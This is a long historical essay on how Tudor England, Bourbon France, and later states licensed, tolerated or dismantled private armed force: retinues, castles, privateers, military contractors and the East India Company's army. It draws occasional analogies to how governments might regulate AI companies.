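Bergavenny never paid the fine in full, and Henry can hardly have expected him to. The debt left him at the king's mercy, and a separate bond barred him from Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Hampshire without royal consent. The affair may have interested contemporaries less than it has later historians. James Ross, who has studied it, points out that no known chronicle or letter of the time mentions the fine.

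Henry VIII pardoned Bergavenny and cancelled the fine when he became king in 1509, according to a biographical note from the University of Toronto Mississauga. In 1512 the French were threatening Calais, and on 20 August Henry commissioned Bergavenny to retain as many men as he could get in Kent, Sussex, Surrey "or elsewhere", and to give them whatever badges or liveries he thought convenient. Retaining men had nearly ruined Bergavenny five years earlier, and the three named counties were among the four from which Henry VII had barred him.

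Most of the men who followed Bergavenny to France in 1513 were his tenants, and few were among those he had been accused of retaining. He may have been wary of recruiting retainers again, but the makeup of his force also suggests that most of a lord's military strength came from his tenants, whom the livery laws did not cover.

### The licences

A licence to retain let a named person keep a stated number of men in addition to the household servants, officers and lawyers the statutes already allowed. Few early licences survive, but Sir Thomas Lovell, one of Henry VII's ministers, evidently had one, because a list from 1508 names 1,365 men he retained. That is nearly three times the number the judges had condemned Bergavenny for retaining in 1507. Henry VII seems to have cared at least as much about who kept a retinue as about how large it was.

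From 1541 royal clerks copied licences more regularly into the patent rolls, the crown's register of its open letters, and had recorded 138 by 1585. Copies in family papers match these entries, so the series is probably nearly complete.

| Reign | Licences | For 200 men | For 100 men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry VIII, from 1541 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Edward VI, 1547–1553 | 67 | 2 | 23 |
| Mary I, 1553–1558 | 40 | 3 | 8 |
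| Elizabeth I, 1558–1585 | 25 | 0 | 6 |

Edward's government issued about ten licences to keep retainers a year, Mary's seven or eight, and Elizabeth's fewer than one. The usual limit was 200 men. A few licences had nothing to do with armed force. The porter of Calais could retain as many servants as he liked for a brewhouse, and a London felt-maker could take on three foreigners to teach his craft.

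Knights received 70 of the licences and peers 41. Many recipients held a royal office, but no office carried a licence automatically, and 23 of the knights had no known post in the household or government. Some grants were probably a mark of rank, since a chief justice licensed to keep 40 men had little need for a fighting force. At least 82 of the licences forbade the holder to recruit the monarch's servants or retainers.

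On 12 April 1550 the crown licensed 31 people to keep retainers. Edward VI, who was twelve, recorded the total in his journal as 2,290 men, then corrected it to 2,340. John Dudley, Earl of Warwick and later Duke of Northumberland, led the government and was behind the grants. Popular risings had shaken England the year before, and an average of 75 extra men each would have helped trusted councillors put down another. The total was far too small for a foreign war, since at least 36,000 English soldiers had gone to capture Boulogne in 1544.

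The government also tried paying for troops directly. In December 1550 it assigned bands of horsemen to thirteen nobles, all of whom already had licences, creating something like a small standing army. It disbanded the horsemen in 1552 because they cost too much. The licences continued, presumably in part because the holders paid their own men.

Dudley's government granted another fifteen licences in the last months of Edward's life, mainly to royal servants and members of the household with connections to the Dudley family. Dudley meant to exclude the king's Catholic half-sister Mary from the succession in favour of Lady Jane Grey, who had married one of Dudley's sons in May. On 17 June 1553 two of his other sons, John and Robert, obtained licences for 100 and 50 men, though John already had a licence on the same terms. David Loades, Dudley's biographer, argued that Dudley used licensed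 retinues to guard against popular disorder and was not preparing to fight for the crown. This reasonably explains the grants in 1550, but the dates and recipients of the 1553 grants suggest that he was building a faction.

Edward died on 6 July. Jane became queen four days later and reigned for nine days. Mary had spent years building a following of neighbours, kinsmen and fellow Catholics in East Anglia and the Thames Valley, and when they gathered, Dudley's side surrendered without a major battle. Dudley's licences had let his allies recruit men legally but did not make those men loyal. This was a harsh test of the licences, because he issued some of them only two days before the king died. Mary continued the practice, licensing five of her own supporters within a few months.

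### The northern lords and the county militia

The crown had the most to lose by disarming the lords on the Scottish border. The 1468 act had allowed the wardens there to give out badges when they needed men to defend the border. Tilly observes that the Percy and Dacre families, with their castles and armies, threatened the king but also shielded him from Scottish invasion. In August 1512 Lord Dacre was sounding out the Scottish king about peace, collecting intelligence from the Scottish treasurer, and sending offenders to Newcastle for trial. Any king who removed him would have needed someone else to do this work.

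In March 1558 Mary gave Thomas Percy, Earl of Northumberland, one of the five licences for 200 men. (His title was separate from the dukedom Dudley held until his execution in 1553.) In 1569 Percy and the Earl of Westmorland, whose father had also held a licence from Mary, led the Northern Rising against Elizabeth. It failed, and by January 1570 dozens of the earls' retainers were prisoners at Durham. Historians have found no case in which the crown prosecuted any of them for illegal retaining, perhaps because rebellion was a much graver charge.

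In 1574 Elizabeth blamed retaining for the revolt, writing that its leaders had led many ignorant people astray by retaining them as servants. She told the president of her council in the north to investigate. Tilly is right that the border lords "eventually fell into line", but one of them did so only after losing a rebellion.

Meanwhile, over the sixteenth century, the crown came to rely less on lords for soldiers and more on county militias, which local officials drew from the ordinary men of each county. The two systems existed side by side for a long time. Eight days after Henry VIII told Bergavenny to recruit in Kent and Sussex, he ordered the justices of the peace and sheriffs of those and other counties to muster men to defend the coast. The shift to militias made noble retinues less necessary and may have done more to weaken them than the livery laws did.

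### Decline without abolition

Elizabeth was the Tudor most consistently hostile to retaining. In January 1572 she issued a proclamation blaming it for factions, riots and rebellion, and announced that penalties under the old statutes would apply from late February. Around the same time, someone in her minister William Cecil's office listed the licences granted since Mary's accession. Over the next thirteen years the crown granted only two more, to the Earl of Rutland and the Archbishop of Canterbury.

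In a second proclamation in 1583, the Crown conceded that nobody had enforced the laws after the first. At least some lords responded this time. Viscount Montague dismissed a retainer, and the Earl of Hertford had all his retainers listed by county. Yet the Earl of Shrewsbury still asked for a licence in 1592, apparently without success, and James I gave one to the Duke of Lennox in 1603. Parliament repealed the retaining laws in 1628, by which time retinues no longer seemed much of a threat. The historian John Adamson dates the final breaking of the nobility's military power to the 1650s, half a century after the last Tudor died.

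The crown therefore licensed retinues for most of the sixteenth century and then let the licences lapse, but it never abolished retaining. The Tudors arguably had a monopoly of violence in the sense that lords needed the monarch's permission to keep extra men, though they enforced it unevenly. They never held anything close to all the armed force in England themselves. Their record is a much better precedent for licensing AI companies than for taking them over.

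The fall in licences may exaggerate the decline in retinues, because a lord who stopped asking for licences might have kept his extra men instead of dismissing them, trusting that nobody would prosecute. No list survives of the men retained under a licence after 1541. A licence of 1562 required the captain of Portland Castle to give the assize judges such a list every year and allowed the judges to replace men they thought unworthy, but none of his lists is known. Robert Dudley, who held licences for 50 men and later for 100, left records of who received his livery in the 1560s, but they do not distinguish licensed retainers from ordinary servants.

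Prosecutions are also a poor guide to how common retaining was in the later Tudor period. Historians have found no significant cases of illegal retaining under Edward VI, Mary or Elizabeth, although Elizabeth complained of the practice in her proclamations. Some retinues certainly survived, since the government excused noblemen's retainers from the county musters in March 1590, two years after the Spanish Armada. It probably expected them to fight in their lords' companies.

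## A case history from France: castles, duels and the great nobles

Unlike the Tudor licences, which dealt with a lord's men, the best-known French measure against private force dealt with fortresses. On 31 July 1626, at Nantes, Louis XIII ordered their demolition throughout the interior of his kingdom. Older histories treat the order as part of a campaign by his chief minister, Cardinal Richelieu, to break the great nobles.

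In the Hanover Historical Texts Project's English translation, *Edict of 1626 ordering the demolition of the feudal castles in France* (1995), the king begins by saying that assemblies of the estates, in which clergy, nobles and townsmen met to advise the crown, had repeatedly begged him and his father to pull down strongholds that guarded no frontier or important route. The Estates of Brittany had asked in 1614 and were asking again that summer. All three orders of the province, including the nobles, made this request, complaining that the garrisons were a useless expense and that the strongholds served as "retreats for divers persons who on the least provocation disturb the provinces".

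The king then ordered the demolition of fortified towns and castles in the interior, and of ancient walls where public peace required it. He spared places that mattered for frontier defence or for other weighty reasons. He presented the measure as a way to save money, alongside a tax cut of 600,000 livres for the following year, but he gave no list of places and no budget for demolishing them.

The words "feudal castles" appear only in the translation's title. The king wrote of strongholds whose garrisons he was paying for, so his own officers already held, at least nominally, some of the places he meant to demolish. He did have reason to distrust the nobility. In August a special court at Nantes condemned the count of Chalais to death for plotting against Richelieu.

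Nobody seems to have counted the fortresses demolished across France. Jeangrand (2011), in *Les usages des châteaux forts urbains en Bourgogne à l'époque moderne*, calls the demolition of castles a little-known subject. A description of Burgundy from the 1770s and 1780s still lists about forty towns with a castle, but it includes ruins, so it doesn't show what share of castles survived.

Demolition orders are a poor guide to which castles were actually demolished. After France occupied the neighbouring duchy of Lorraine in the 1630s, Richelieu and a marshal sorted its strongholds into those to keep, those to raze and those to leave alone. Muller (2019), in *Le lys face aux armoiries. L'offensive nobiliaire de Richelieu en Lorraine (1632-1642)*, found demolition commissions for sixteen of them. Workmen dismantled some of the sixteen, such as the castle at Forbach, but owners or occupiers repaired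 others, which came down only decades later.

Private interest also affected the choice of castles to demolish. Olivier Maurault relates that Richelieu wanted the seat of his new duchy to outshine every castle nearby, so he bought castles such as Loudun, Mirebeau and Champigny, or traded land for them, and razed them.

### Demolition in the county of Foix

The best local record comes from Foix, a small county in the Pyrenees with several Protestant towns. *La démolition des châteaux de Mérens et de Montgailhard en 1638* (Pailhès, 2025) uses the county's archives and the memoir of a local priest, Delescazes, to follow the demolitions one by one. The crown ordered each demolition separately, in most cases years after 1626.

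| Date of order | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1612 | Varilhes castle | Razed in January 1613 |
| 1622, repeated in 1629 and 1632 | Walls of Saverdun | Delayed by Protestant appeals, razed early in 1633 |
| July 1629 | Pamiers castle | Razed that summer |
| October 1632 | Castles of Montaut, Tarascon, La Bastide-de-Sérou and Roquefixade | Razed in 1633 |
| 1634 | Mazères castle | Left unfinished |
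| 1634, announced but never issued | Foix castle | Still standing |
| April 1638 | Castles of Mérens and Montgailhard | Razed in 1638 |

The king usually sent a commission to the governor, who appointed someone to run each demolition. In 1632 Louis told the governor to make the people of each place and its neighbours do the work as forced labour, but in such a way that they had no reason to complain. In other cases a contractor did the job for a fixed price. Villagers bore much of the burden, but they seem to have wanted the castles gone. In 1637 the royal council ordered the county of Foix to pay for four garrisons every year. The Estates of Foix sent a deputy to argue that the soldiers were useless, and the king cancelled the charge and ordered two of the castles razed.

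One of these was Mérens. On 10 June 1638 Jean Juge, an officer of the county militia, arrived with the king's order and found the gate shut. A soldier on the wall refused to give his name. He said that his captain had gone to court to get the order changed, and that the garrison would rather be buried in the ruins than break its promise to the captain. Juge declared the soldiers rebels, forbade the villagers to feed them, and had the militia dig a trench up to the outer wall. On 13 June the soldier gave in and marched out with six companions. They kept their weapons. A building contractor began work three days later and finished by the 23rd. The castle's two small cannon were sent to Foix.

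At Montgailhard the captain, Jean de Montchaux, had six soldiers, a partly ruined house and a few muskets that he said were his own. He did not resist. He asked for three weeks to seek repayment from the king for repairs and for soldiers he had kept there at his own expense, but Juge refused.

Foix castle survived, apparently through a trick. When the governor announced in 1634 that the king meant to demolish it, most of the town council were ready to obey, probably because they were tired of the garrison. The local bishop was already planning to use the stone for his cathedral. The governor then sent the royal council a petition to keep the castle. He said it came from the town's leading citizens, but the signatories were some of its poorest craftsmen.

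Pailhès concludes that the earlier castles were demolished because rebels had held them or might hold them, and the last ones because they cost too much, though the motives overlapped. The reason given in the king's commission of 1632 was troublemakers, while Delescazes attributed the same demolitions to expense. Money clearly mattered by 1638. France was then at war with Spain, and Mérens guarded a mountain route towards the Spanish frontier, so the exemption of 1626 should have protected it.

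Tilly's theory can explain this, because he expects war to make rulers short of money. Desierto and Koyama's can too, because a castle that seven men surrendered in three days had lost most of its military value. But neither theory quite describes what the crown was removing, because the captains of Mérens and Montgailhard held their castles by commission and were not independent lords. The crown's problem at Mérens was that the soldiers put their captain's orders above the king's.

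### Duels and the Protestant fortresses

Louis had issued an edict against duelling in February 1626, five months before the order on fortresses. Earlier laws had set penalties so severe that courtiers kept begging the king for pardons, and he kept granting them. He now lowered most of the penalties to make them certain. Duellists would lose their offices, pensions and a third of their property. A challenger would lose half his property and be banished for three years. Death remained the penalty for bringing seconds or for issuing a challenge that led to a second offence. The king swore that he would never knowingly pardon anyone under the edict and made his secretaries swear not to sign pardons.

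The edict also gave nobles another way to settle quarrels. Provincial governors and the marshals of France, the army's highest officers, would judge insults and order amends. These judges were nobles themselves and acted in the king's name. The king promised to treat a refusal to duel as proof of courage and to reward it with military posts.

In 1627 the count of Montmorency-Bouteville fought a duel in a Paris square in broad daylight, and the king had him beheaded despite pleas from the greatest families in France. Duelling continued, and the crown issued new edicts against it in 1643 and 1651. Richelieu had grown up with this kind of violence. Rehman's *Raison d'Etat* describes how a neighbouring family killed the cardinal's uncle, and how the cardinal's father, then a seventeen-year-old page, ambushed and murdered the neighbouring lord in return.

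France's Protestants, the Huguenots, were a more formidable armed power, and they held many of their fortresses with royal permission. *Une solution armée de coexistence* traces these grants from four towns in 1570 to eight in 1576 and about fifteen in 1577. In 1598 Henry IV's Edict of Nantes and its accompanying private warrants let them keep and garrison every place they had held the previous summer. This was meant to make peace possible between people who did not trust each other.

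The arrangement broke down in the 1620s in a series of Protestant revolts. In 1627 the royal army besieged La Rochelle, the Huguenots' main port, and closed the harbour with a sea wall. When the town surrendered in October 1628, about 5,000 of its roughly 27,000 inhabitants remained. The other rebel towns submitted under the Peace of Alais in June 1629. Protestants kept their right to worship, but every rebel town had to pull down its walls.

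The king put these terms into law the next month. In the text given in Musée protestant's *L'Edit de Nîmes du 20 juillet 1629* (2014), he says the towns themselves had offered to raze their fortifications. The offer was hardly voluntary, since the king held hostages from the towns until the demolition was complete, as a further passage in Musée virtuel du protestantisme's *Édit de Nîmes du 20 juillet 1629* (2014) shows. He also hoped that God would bring the Protestants back to the Catholic Church. Richelieu punished their commander, the duke of Rohan, by razing his castles at Blain and Josselin. As Muller points out, a castle was part of what made a man noble, so losing them humiliated Rohan publicly as well as weakening him militarily.

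Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes in 1685 and banned Protestant worship. By then the Huguenots had no fortresses to withdraw into, so the revocation is roughly what Desierto and Koyama's model of castles and royal promises would predict. But the Huguenots had been disarmed fifty-six years earlier, and they had lost their last wars while they still had fortresses. Disarming them made the revocation easier, but it does not explain why the king wanted it.

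### Rebels in royal service

In 1632 Henri de Montmorency, governor of Languedoc and one of the greatest nobles in France, joined a revolt led by the king's brother Gaston. Royal troops wounded and captured him at Castelnaudary. On 28 October the king signed the order against the four castles in Foix while he was in Toulouse, and Montmorency was beheaded there two days later. The revolt had also reached Foix, where Montchaux, the captain at Montgailhard, had kept fourteen soldiers in his castle for three months because he had heard that someone planned to seize it.

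The execution frightened people, but it did not end noble rebellion. Gregory (2012), in *The End of Richelieu*, studied the cardinal's last six years and found that rebels did surprisingly well. In 1637 the threat of a rising won them major concessions. In 1641 an army of princes with Habsburg support defeated a royal army at La Marfée and won concessions again. The crown punished very few of the nobles involved and later pardoned many of those it had punished.

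The Fronde, a series of revolts between 1648 and 1653, was worse. Louis XIV was a child, and Cardinal Mazarin governed for him and his mother. The Parlement of Paris, a law court that registered royal edicts, resisted new taxes and forced the government to recall most of the intendants, its agents in the provinces. The great nobles then took up arms. The prince of Condé, who had won a famous victory over Spain at Rocroi, fought the king with Spanish help. In July 1652 Gaston's daughter had the guns of the Bastille fired at the royal army.

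The French crown lacked a monopoly on force in Weber's sense. Many castles were gone, but a prince could still raise an army from the regiments he commanded, the provinces and towns he governed, and the lesser nobles who relied on him for favours. He held most of this power by royal appointment, so the crown had authorised his force without controlling it, much as Edward IV had done with Warwick at Calais.

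### What changed after the Fronde

Michel Le Tellier, secretary of state for war from 1643, and his son the marquis de Louvois gradually brought the army under central direction. Their officials improved supplies and discipline, and counted the men in each company, which made it harder for captains to draw pay for soldiers who did not exist. The duke of Épernon, as colonel general of the infantry, had controlled the choice of many officers. When he died in 1661, Louis XIV abolished the post and made these appointments himself. In 1675 the king ranked his generals by seniority, which left them less room to quarrel over who should command.

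Nobles still bought regiments and companies and paid some of the units' costs themselves. But a French colonel needed a royal commission to lead his regiment, and he could not take the regiment to another paymaster, as the contractors of the Thirty Years' War sometimes did. The crown had taken over the right to appoint, move and dismiss commanders.

The intendants returned after the Fronde and eventually became permanent. An intendant supervised taxes, justice and public order in his province. He held a commission that the king could withdraw, whereas most royal judges and tax officials had bought their posts and could pass them to their heirs for an annual fee. Even so, the king usually chose men who had earlier bought a legal office.

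The sale of offices gave wealthy people a stake in the government and raised money for armed force. In February 1626, the month of the duelling edict, the king created three new inspectors of iron in every district and set aside the money from selling these posts for building warships. A count in the 1660s found about 46,000 offices for sale across the kingdom.

Nobles had other reasons to co-operate. Most of them were exempt from the *taille*, the main direct tax, and the duelling edict threatened to make anyone who defied the marshals' judgment pay it. Great families also received pensions, governorships and army commands. Some ministers grew very rich. *From Bouthillier to Chavigny* describes how Claude Bouthillier, one of Richelieu's dependants, greatly increased his fortune as head of the royal finances between 1632 and 1643 and spent it on land.

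The king could stop a pension at once, but an office was harder to confiscate because its owner had paid for it and taking it could put off future buyers. Offices may therefore have helped hold the king to his promises, as castles do in Desierto and Koyama's model, but mainly his promises to judges and financiers. The old military families depended more on favours that the king could withdraw.

### Did the crown crush the nobles or pay them?

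In the traditional account, given in an old encyclopedia article at CCEL, an online library of Christian texts, Richelieu reduced provincial governors to military commanders, abolished the offices of constable and grand admiral because their power might be dangerous, remorselessly enforced the duelling edict, and demolished the castles. In this account, the result was absolutism, in which the king could tax and legislate without the consent of a representative assembly.

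This account comes partly from the winners. Gregory notes that Richelieu listed reducing the power of the great nobles among his main aims, and that later writers believed him. Collins, in *The State in Early Modern France*, finds the same idea in a painting from about 1620, in which Henry IV's modern light cavalry defeats rebels dressed as medieval knights.

William Beik offered a different reading in *Absolutism and Society in Seventeenth-Century France* (1985), a study of Languedoc. He argued that Louis XIV succeeded there because he co-operated with the local ruling class better than earlier governments had. In his account, peasants paid the taxes and the crown shared the proceeds with the province's notables, who received much of the money as salaries, gifts and interest on loans. Royal authority also protected the notables' position.

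Collins also rejects the idea that the monarchy was at war with its aristocracy. He argues that the king relied on landed nobles for his army, on people in commerce for his taxes, and on a compromise with landowners for his courts. In *Empire of Fear* he adds that between 1576 and 1614, subjects from several levels of society asked the king to use his absolute power to make reforms they wanted. The Breton request for demolitions fits this account. Representative assemblies also survived. Loiseau, in *Les cérémonies de la parole aux États de Bourgogne (1600-1715)*, counts four large provinces and sixteen small ones that still had Estates in the late eighteenth century, and Jeangrand describes the Estates of Burgundy as voting and collecting taxes.

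The revisionists better explain how government ordinarily ran, but the nobles who collaborated with the crown were not its equals. Montmorency and Rohan both lost to the king, who could kill Montmorency and demolish Rohan's castles. Collins also points out that higher royal taxes reduced what tenants could pay their landlords, so the crown and the landlords competed for the same money. Gregory accepts that Richelieu tried to ally with great nobles, but adds that he favoured one faction and so drove the others to revolt. The crown seems to have coerced a few nobles while paying the nobility as a class.

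A government that followed this example with AI companies would probably leave many executives and investors rich. It would control who ran the most capable systems, punish a few who defied it, and give the rest contracts, posts and a share of the revenue.

### The order of events and their causes

The order of events in France is fairly well documented. The crown licensed Protestant fortresses from 1570, razed most of the strongholds in Foix between 1629 and 1638, and faced its most dangerous noble revolt about ten years later. It gained firm control of the army only after that. Destroying the castles therefore cannot by itself have made the nobility obedient. Nor did the king wait until he had built a modern army and administration to disarm his subjects, since at Mérens he relied on a county militia and a local builder.

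It is much harder to say why the revolts stopped. In the twenty years or so after the Fronde, Louis XIV grew up and began to rule without a chief minister, Spain made peace and stopped supporting French rebels, the intendants came back, and the crown took over the appointment of infantry officers. Gregory emphasizes Spanish support and Louis's wider distribution of patronage. But these changes came so close together that one country's history is not enough to separate their effects. Nor is it enough to establish whether war strengthened the crown, because the long war with Spain gave the king a reason to build a larger army, but the taxes he raised for it helped to bring on the Fronde.

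## The record of privateers, mercenaries and company armies

The French princes who fought in the Fronde used forces that the king himself had given them. Governments ran a similar risk whenever they licensed private people to wage war for them, and for about three centuries most of them thought it worth running. A merchant who already owned a ship could be raiding the enemy within weeks, long before a dockyard could build a warship. Licensing was also cheap for the treasury, mostly because other people paid. Privateers lived off the merchant ships they captured, hired armies lived off the provinces they occupied, and the people of Bengal paid for the East India Company's soldiers. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026) argue in *Outsourcing the final frontier* that chartered companies, the trading companies to which European states gave monopolies and often the right to wage war, also let those states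 project power while disclaiming responsibility for it.

### Privateers and the Declaration of Paris

A shipowner who wanted to go privateering applied for a letter of marque, which named his ship and the enemy he could attack. He posted a bond that he would lose if his crew broke the rules. In the United States in 1812, the bond was $5,000, or $10,000 for a ship with more than 150 men. The crew usually served for a share of the takings instead of a wage.

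A privateer did not own a captured ship or its cargo until a prize court awarded them to him. He put some of his men aboard the ship and sent it to a friendly port, where a judge read its papers and questioned its crew to find out whether the ship and cargo belonged to the enemy. If they did, the court had them sold, and the privateer's owners and crew divided the money. If not, the court gave them back and could make the privateer pay damages. These courts gave a government a good deal of control over a privateer's profits, though it had little control over him at sea.

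The War of 1812 shows the scale of privateering. Edgar Maclay's *A History of American Privateers* (1899), whose old count writers still repeat, lists 517 American privateers and only 23 ships in the navy. The privateers took about 1,300 prizes and the navy 254. Each privateer took only two or three on average, against eleven for each naval ship, so the strength of privateering lay in the number of ships. Privateers mostly avoided warships, which could sink them and carried little worth selling. They also competed with the navy for sailors, and some of their crews turned to piracy when peace came.

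Seven powers, including Britain, declared privateering abolished in the Declaration of Paris on 16 April 1856, just after the Crimean War. Dozens of other states joined later. To secure the ban, Britain gave up its navy's long-claimed right to seize enemy goods on neutral ships, except for contraband such as weapons. The ban removed a threat to Britain's merchant fleet, the largest in the world. During the war, British ministers had worried that American shipowners would take letters of marque from Russia.

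The United States refused to sign the Declaration of Paris. Its secretary of state, William Marcy, replied that a country with a small navy needed private ships in wartime, and that large permanent navies and armies were a danger to civil liberty. He offered to give up privateers if the other powers stopped their navies from capturing private property at sea, apart from contraband, but they never agreed. In 1861, after the Confederacy offered letters of marque, Washington tried to join the declaration. Britain and France would not let its accession affect the civil war already under way, and the talks failed.

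The declaration is better evidence about agreements between states than about a state disarming its rivals, since no privateer had threatened to overthrow the British government. Britain, the strongest naval power, wanted the ban because it had more to lose from other countries' privateers than to gain from its own. Marcy's reply also shows that a government could prefer private force because it saw the alternative, a bigger state, as a threat to liberty.

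### Letters of marque against cartels and hackers

The US Constitution still allows Congress to grant letters of marque, though the country has issued none since the War of 1812, according to Deseret News' *Mike Lee wants American privateers to seize drug cartel property* (2025). Representative Tim Burchett introduced the *Cartel Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* in the House in February 2025, and Senator Mike Lee introduced a Senate version that December. Both bills would let the president commission privateers against drug cartels. Neither had become law by July 2026, when the two men proposed something similar for cyberspace.

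*Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026) summarises their second bill, which would let private hackers raid foreign attackers and seize their assets. The hackers would have to post a bond and log everything they did. The president could claim up to 15% of what they recovered to fund bounties. The bill also bars lawsuits over acts that a letter authorises, so anyone the hackers raided by mistake could apparently not sue them, whereas an eighteenth-century merchant could go to a prize court.

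By late September this bill was "going nowhere", according to *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026). A separate proposal for a pilot programme allowing contractors to carry out cyber operations had got further. The Senate Armed Services Committee backed it in June, and it would become law if it stayed in the annual defence bill (Isenberg, 2026, *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations*).

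On 12 August, without waiting for Congress, President Trump signed a memorandum that allows vetted American companies to spy on foreign criminal groups' computers and disrupt or destroy them. The memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), requires officials from the Justice and Homeland Security departments to review every operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure anybody, or that would count as a use of force under international law. The departments may also demand a bond of at least $1 million.

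Newspapers called these companies privateers, but unlike privateers they will not choose their own targets or keep what they take. Hardy points out that the memorandum never mentions prizes, offers no apparent financial incentive, and relies on a reading of computer crime law that no court has tested. The memorandum excludes groups that belong to a foreign government or work wholly under its direction, but officials are to assume that a group does neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Hardy's complaint that it excludes hackers linked to foreign states, who do the most damage, is therefore only partly right. In mid-October the administration was still choosing people to run the programme and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

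Two experts quoted in The Straits Times' *US takes risky bet on private ‘pirates’ to combat cybercrime* (2026) disagree about why privateering ended. Ari Redbord, a former prosecutor who now works for an analytics firm, says it broke down because nobody could watch a ship once it left port, whereas officials can now follow an operation throughout. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, says governments gave it up because it became more trouble than it was worth. Woodward's account fits 1856 better, because Britain would have wanted to end other countries' privateering even if it could have monitored its own perfectly.

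### Wallenstein and the military contractors

On land, a ruler who needed troops signed a contract with a colonel, who raised a regiment with his own or borrowed money. The colonel expected to recover his investment from the ruler's pay, from plunder, and from "contributions", regular payments that an army demanded from towns and villages in return for not looting them. Such contributions are close to what Tilly meant by a racket. The historian Fritz Redlich counted roughly 1,500 such contractors in the German lands in the era of the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648).

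Albrecht von Wallenstein, a Bohemian nobleman, ran the largest of these businesses. He had grown rich by buying estates that the emperor, Ferdinand II, had confiscated from Protestant rebels. In 1625 he offered to raise an army at almost no cost to the emperor, and Ferdinand authorised 24,000 men. Within a few years Wallenstein had more than 100,000 on paper. His banker, Hans de Witte, lent him money against contributions that the army had yet to collect. Ferdinand could not repay Wallenstein and in 1628 gave him the duchy of Mecklenburg instead, after driving out its dukes.

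The leading German princes feared the army and resented paying for it. In 1630 they pressed Ferdinand into dismissing Wallenstein, and de Witte, who was ruined, drowned himself. A year later the Swedes shattered the other main Catholic army at Breitenfeld, and Ferdinand had to ask Wallenstein to come back. Wallenstein then began negotiating with the emperor's enemies on his own account. In January 1634 he had his colonels sign a promise to stand by him. Ferdinand secretly released them from their duty to obey Wallenstein, and most deserted him. On 25 February a few Irish, Scottish and English officers killed him at Eger, in western Bohemia, and Ferdinand rewarded them with land.

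Wallenstein had recruited the army and arranged its credit, yet it did not follow him against Emperor Ferdinand. His colonels had their own money at stake, and they probably thought Ferdinand more likely than an outlaw to repay them. Ferdinand kept the army in service, and his son took command of it and defeated the Swedes at Nördlingen in September.

In *The Business of War* (2012), David Parrott argues that military contracting strengthened the states that used it, whereas many older histories treat it as a sign of weak government. Contractors had credit, suppliers and experienced soldiers that no royal administration could match, and a colonel who had invested in his regiment had good reason to preserve it. Parrott also thinks later armies differed less from contracted ones than they appear to, since many eighteenth-century officers still put private money into their units.

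Wallenstein's career gives Parrott's thesis some support. Wallenstein provided Ferdinand with an army that the imperial treasury could not have paid for, but Ferdinand later had him murdered because he found no safer way to remove him. Most of the other contractors were too small to defy anybody, which suggests that the danger came from letting one man organise nearly the whole army rather than from contracting itself.

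### Why governments stopped hiring

Contractors on Wallenstein's scale had largely disappeared by 1700, but the trade in foreign troops continued. To fight the American rebels, Britain hired about 30,000 Germans from princes such as the ruler of Hesse-Kassel. By then the main sellers were governments. Private contractors had lost their place long before the trade ended, and the best-known explanations of its end are mostly about the later period.

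Janice Thomson, in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994), emphasises that people who fought abroad for pay could unintentionally drag their own country into a war. In 1793 a French envoy, Edmond Genêt, commissioned privateers in American ports and recruited Americans for attacks on Spanish territory, though the United States was neutral. Congress responded in 1794 with a law against enlisting on American soil for a foreign power, and Britain passed a comparable law in 1819. Thomson's argument explains well why a government would stop its people from fighting for other countries, but less clearly why a government would stop hiring foreigners itself.

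Deborah Avant's *From Mercenary to Citizen Armies* (2000) examines the states that hired mercenaries. Reformers in several countries already thought that citizens would fight better than hired men, but they needed a political opportunity. Prussia's reformers got one when Napoleon crushed the Prussian army in 1806. Britain suffered no such defeat and was still recruiting foreigners in 1855, for the Crimean War.

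Sarah Percy argues in *Mercenaries* (2007) that a moral objection dating back to the Middle Ages was decisive. People despised mercenaries for fighting without a proper cause and outside the control of a legitimate authority, which limited what rulers could decently do. She can point to 1854, when opponents in the British Parliament attacked the plan to enlist foreigners as shameful. The plan passed anyway, and the government raised several thousand Germans, Swiss and Italians, though the Crimean War ended before they fought. The objection was clearly real, but it was not strong enough to prevail while Britain was short of soldiers, so Avant has the better case on timing.

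These explanations are compatible. None of them depends on a ruler's fear that hired soldiers would overthrow him, the fear that matters most in the argument about AI companies.

### The East India Company's army

The English East India Company kept a private army for far longer than Wallenstein did. Queen Elizabeth chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. Swati Srivastava traces its later powers in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022). From 1661 it could raise its own forces, choose their commanders, and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers, and from 1677 it could mint money. Sending a letter from London to India and getting a reply took about ten months, so the Company's men in India often started and finished wars before the directors heard of them.

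In 1757 Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the East India Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company could now pay for soldiers out of taxes as well as trade. In 1769 Clive told Parliament that it had 50,000 men. By 1803 it had about 200,000, roughly twice as many as the standing British army, according to an essay by the historian William Dalrymple that DT Next reprinted from the New York Times in August 2026.

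| Date | The Company | The British state |
|---|---|---|
| 1765–67 | Gains the right to tax Bengal | Accepts £400,000 a year and leaves ownership of Bengal unsettled |
| 1772–73 | Runs out of money | Lends it about £1.4 million and puts a governor-general over its Indian territories |
| 1784 | Has just fought the Marathas and Mysore | Appoints six commissioners to supervise it and forbids wars of conquest |
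| 1803 | Has about 200,000 soldiers | Leaves its army in place |
| 1813, 1833 | Becomes purely a government | Ends its monopoly of Indian trade, then its trading altogether |
| 1857–58 | Loses control of much of its Bengal army | Takes over its territory and forces |

The Company's army quadrupled after Parliament began to regulate the Company, despite a law against conquest. Regulation did give the state more say over who governed in India and what they were supposed to do. Parliament had reasons to be lenient. Bengal's revenue helped the British treasury, the Company's stock helped support public credit, and Dalrymple reports that about 40% of members of Parliament held shares.

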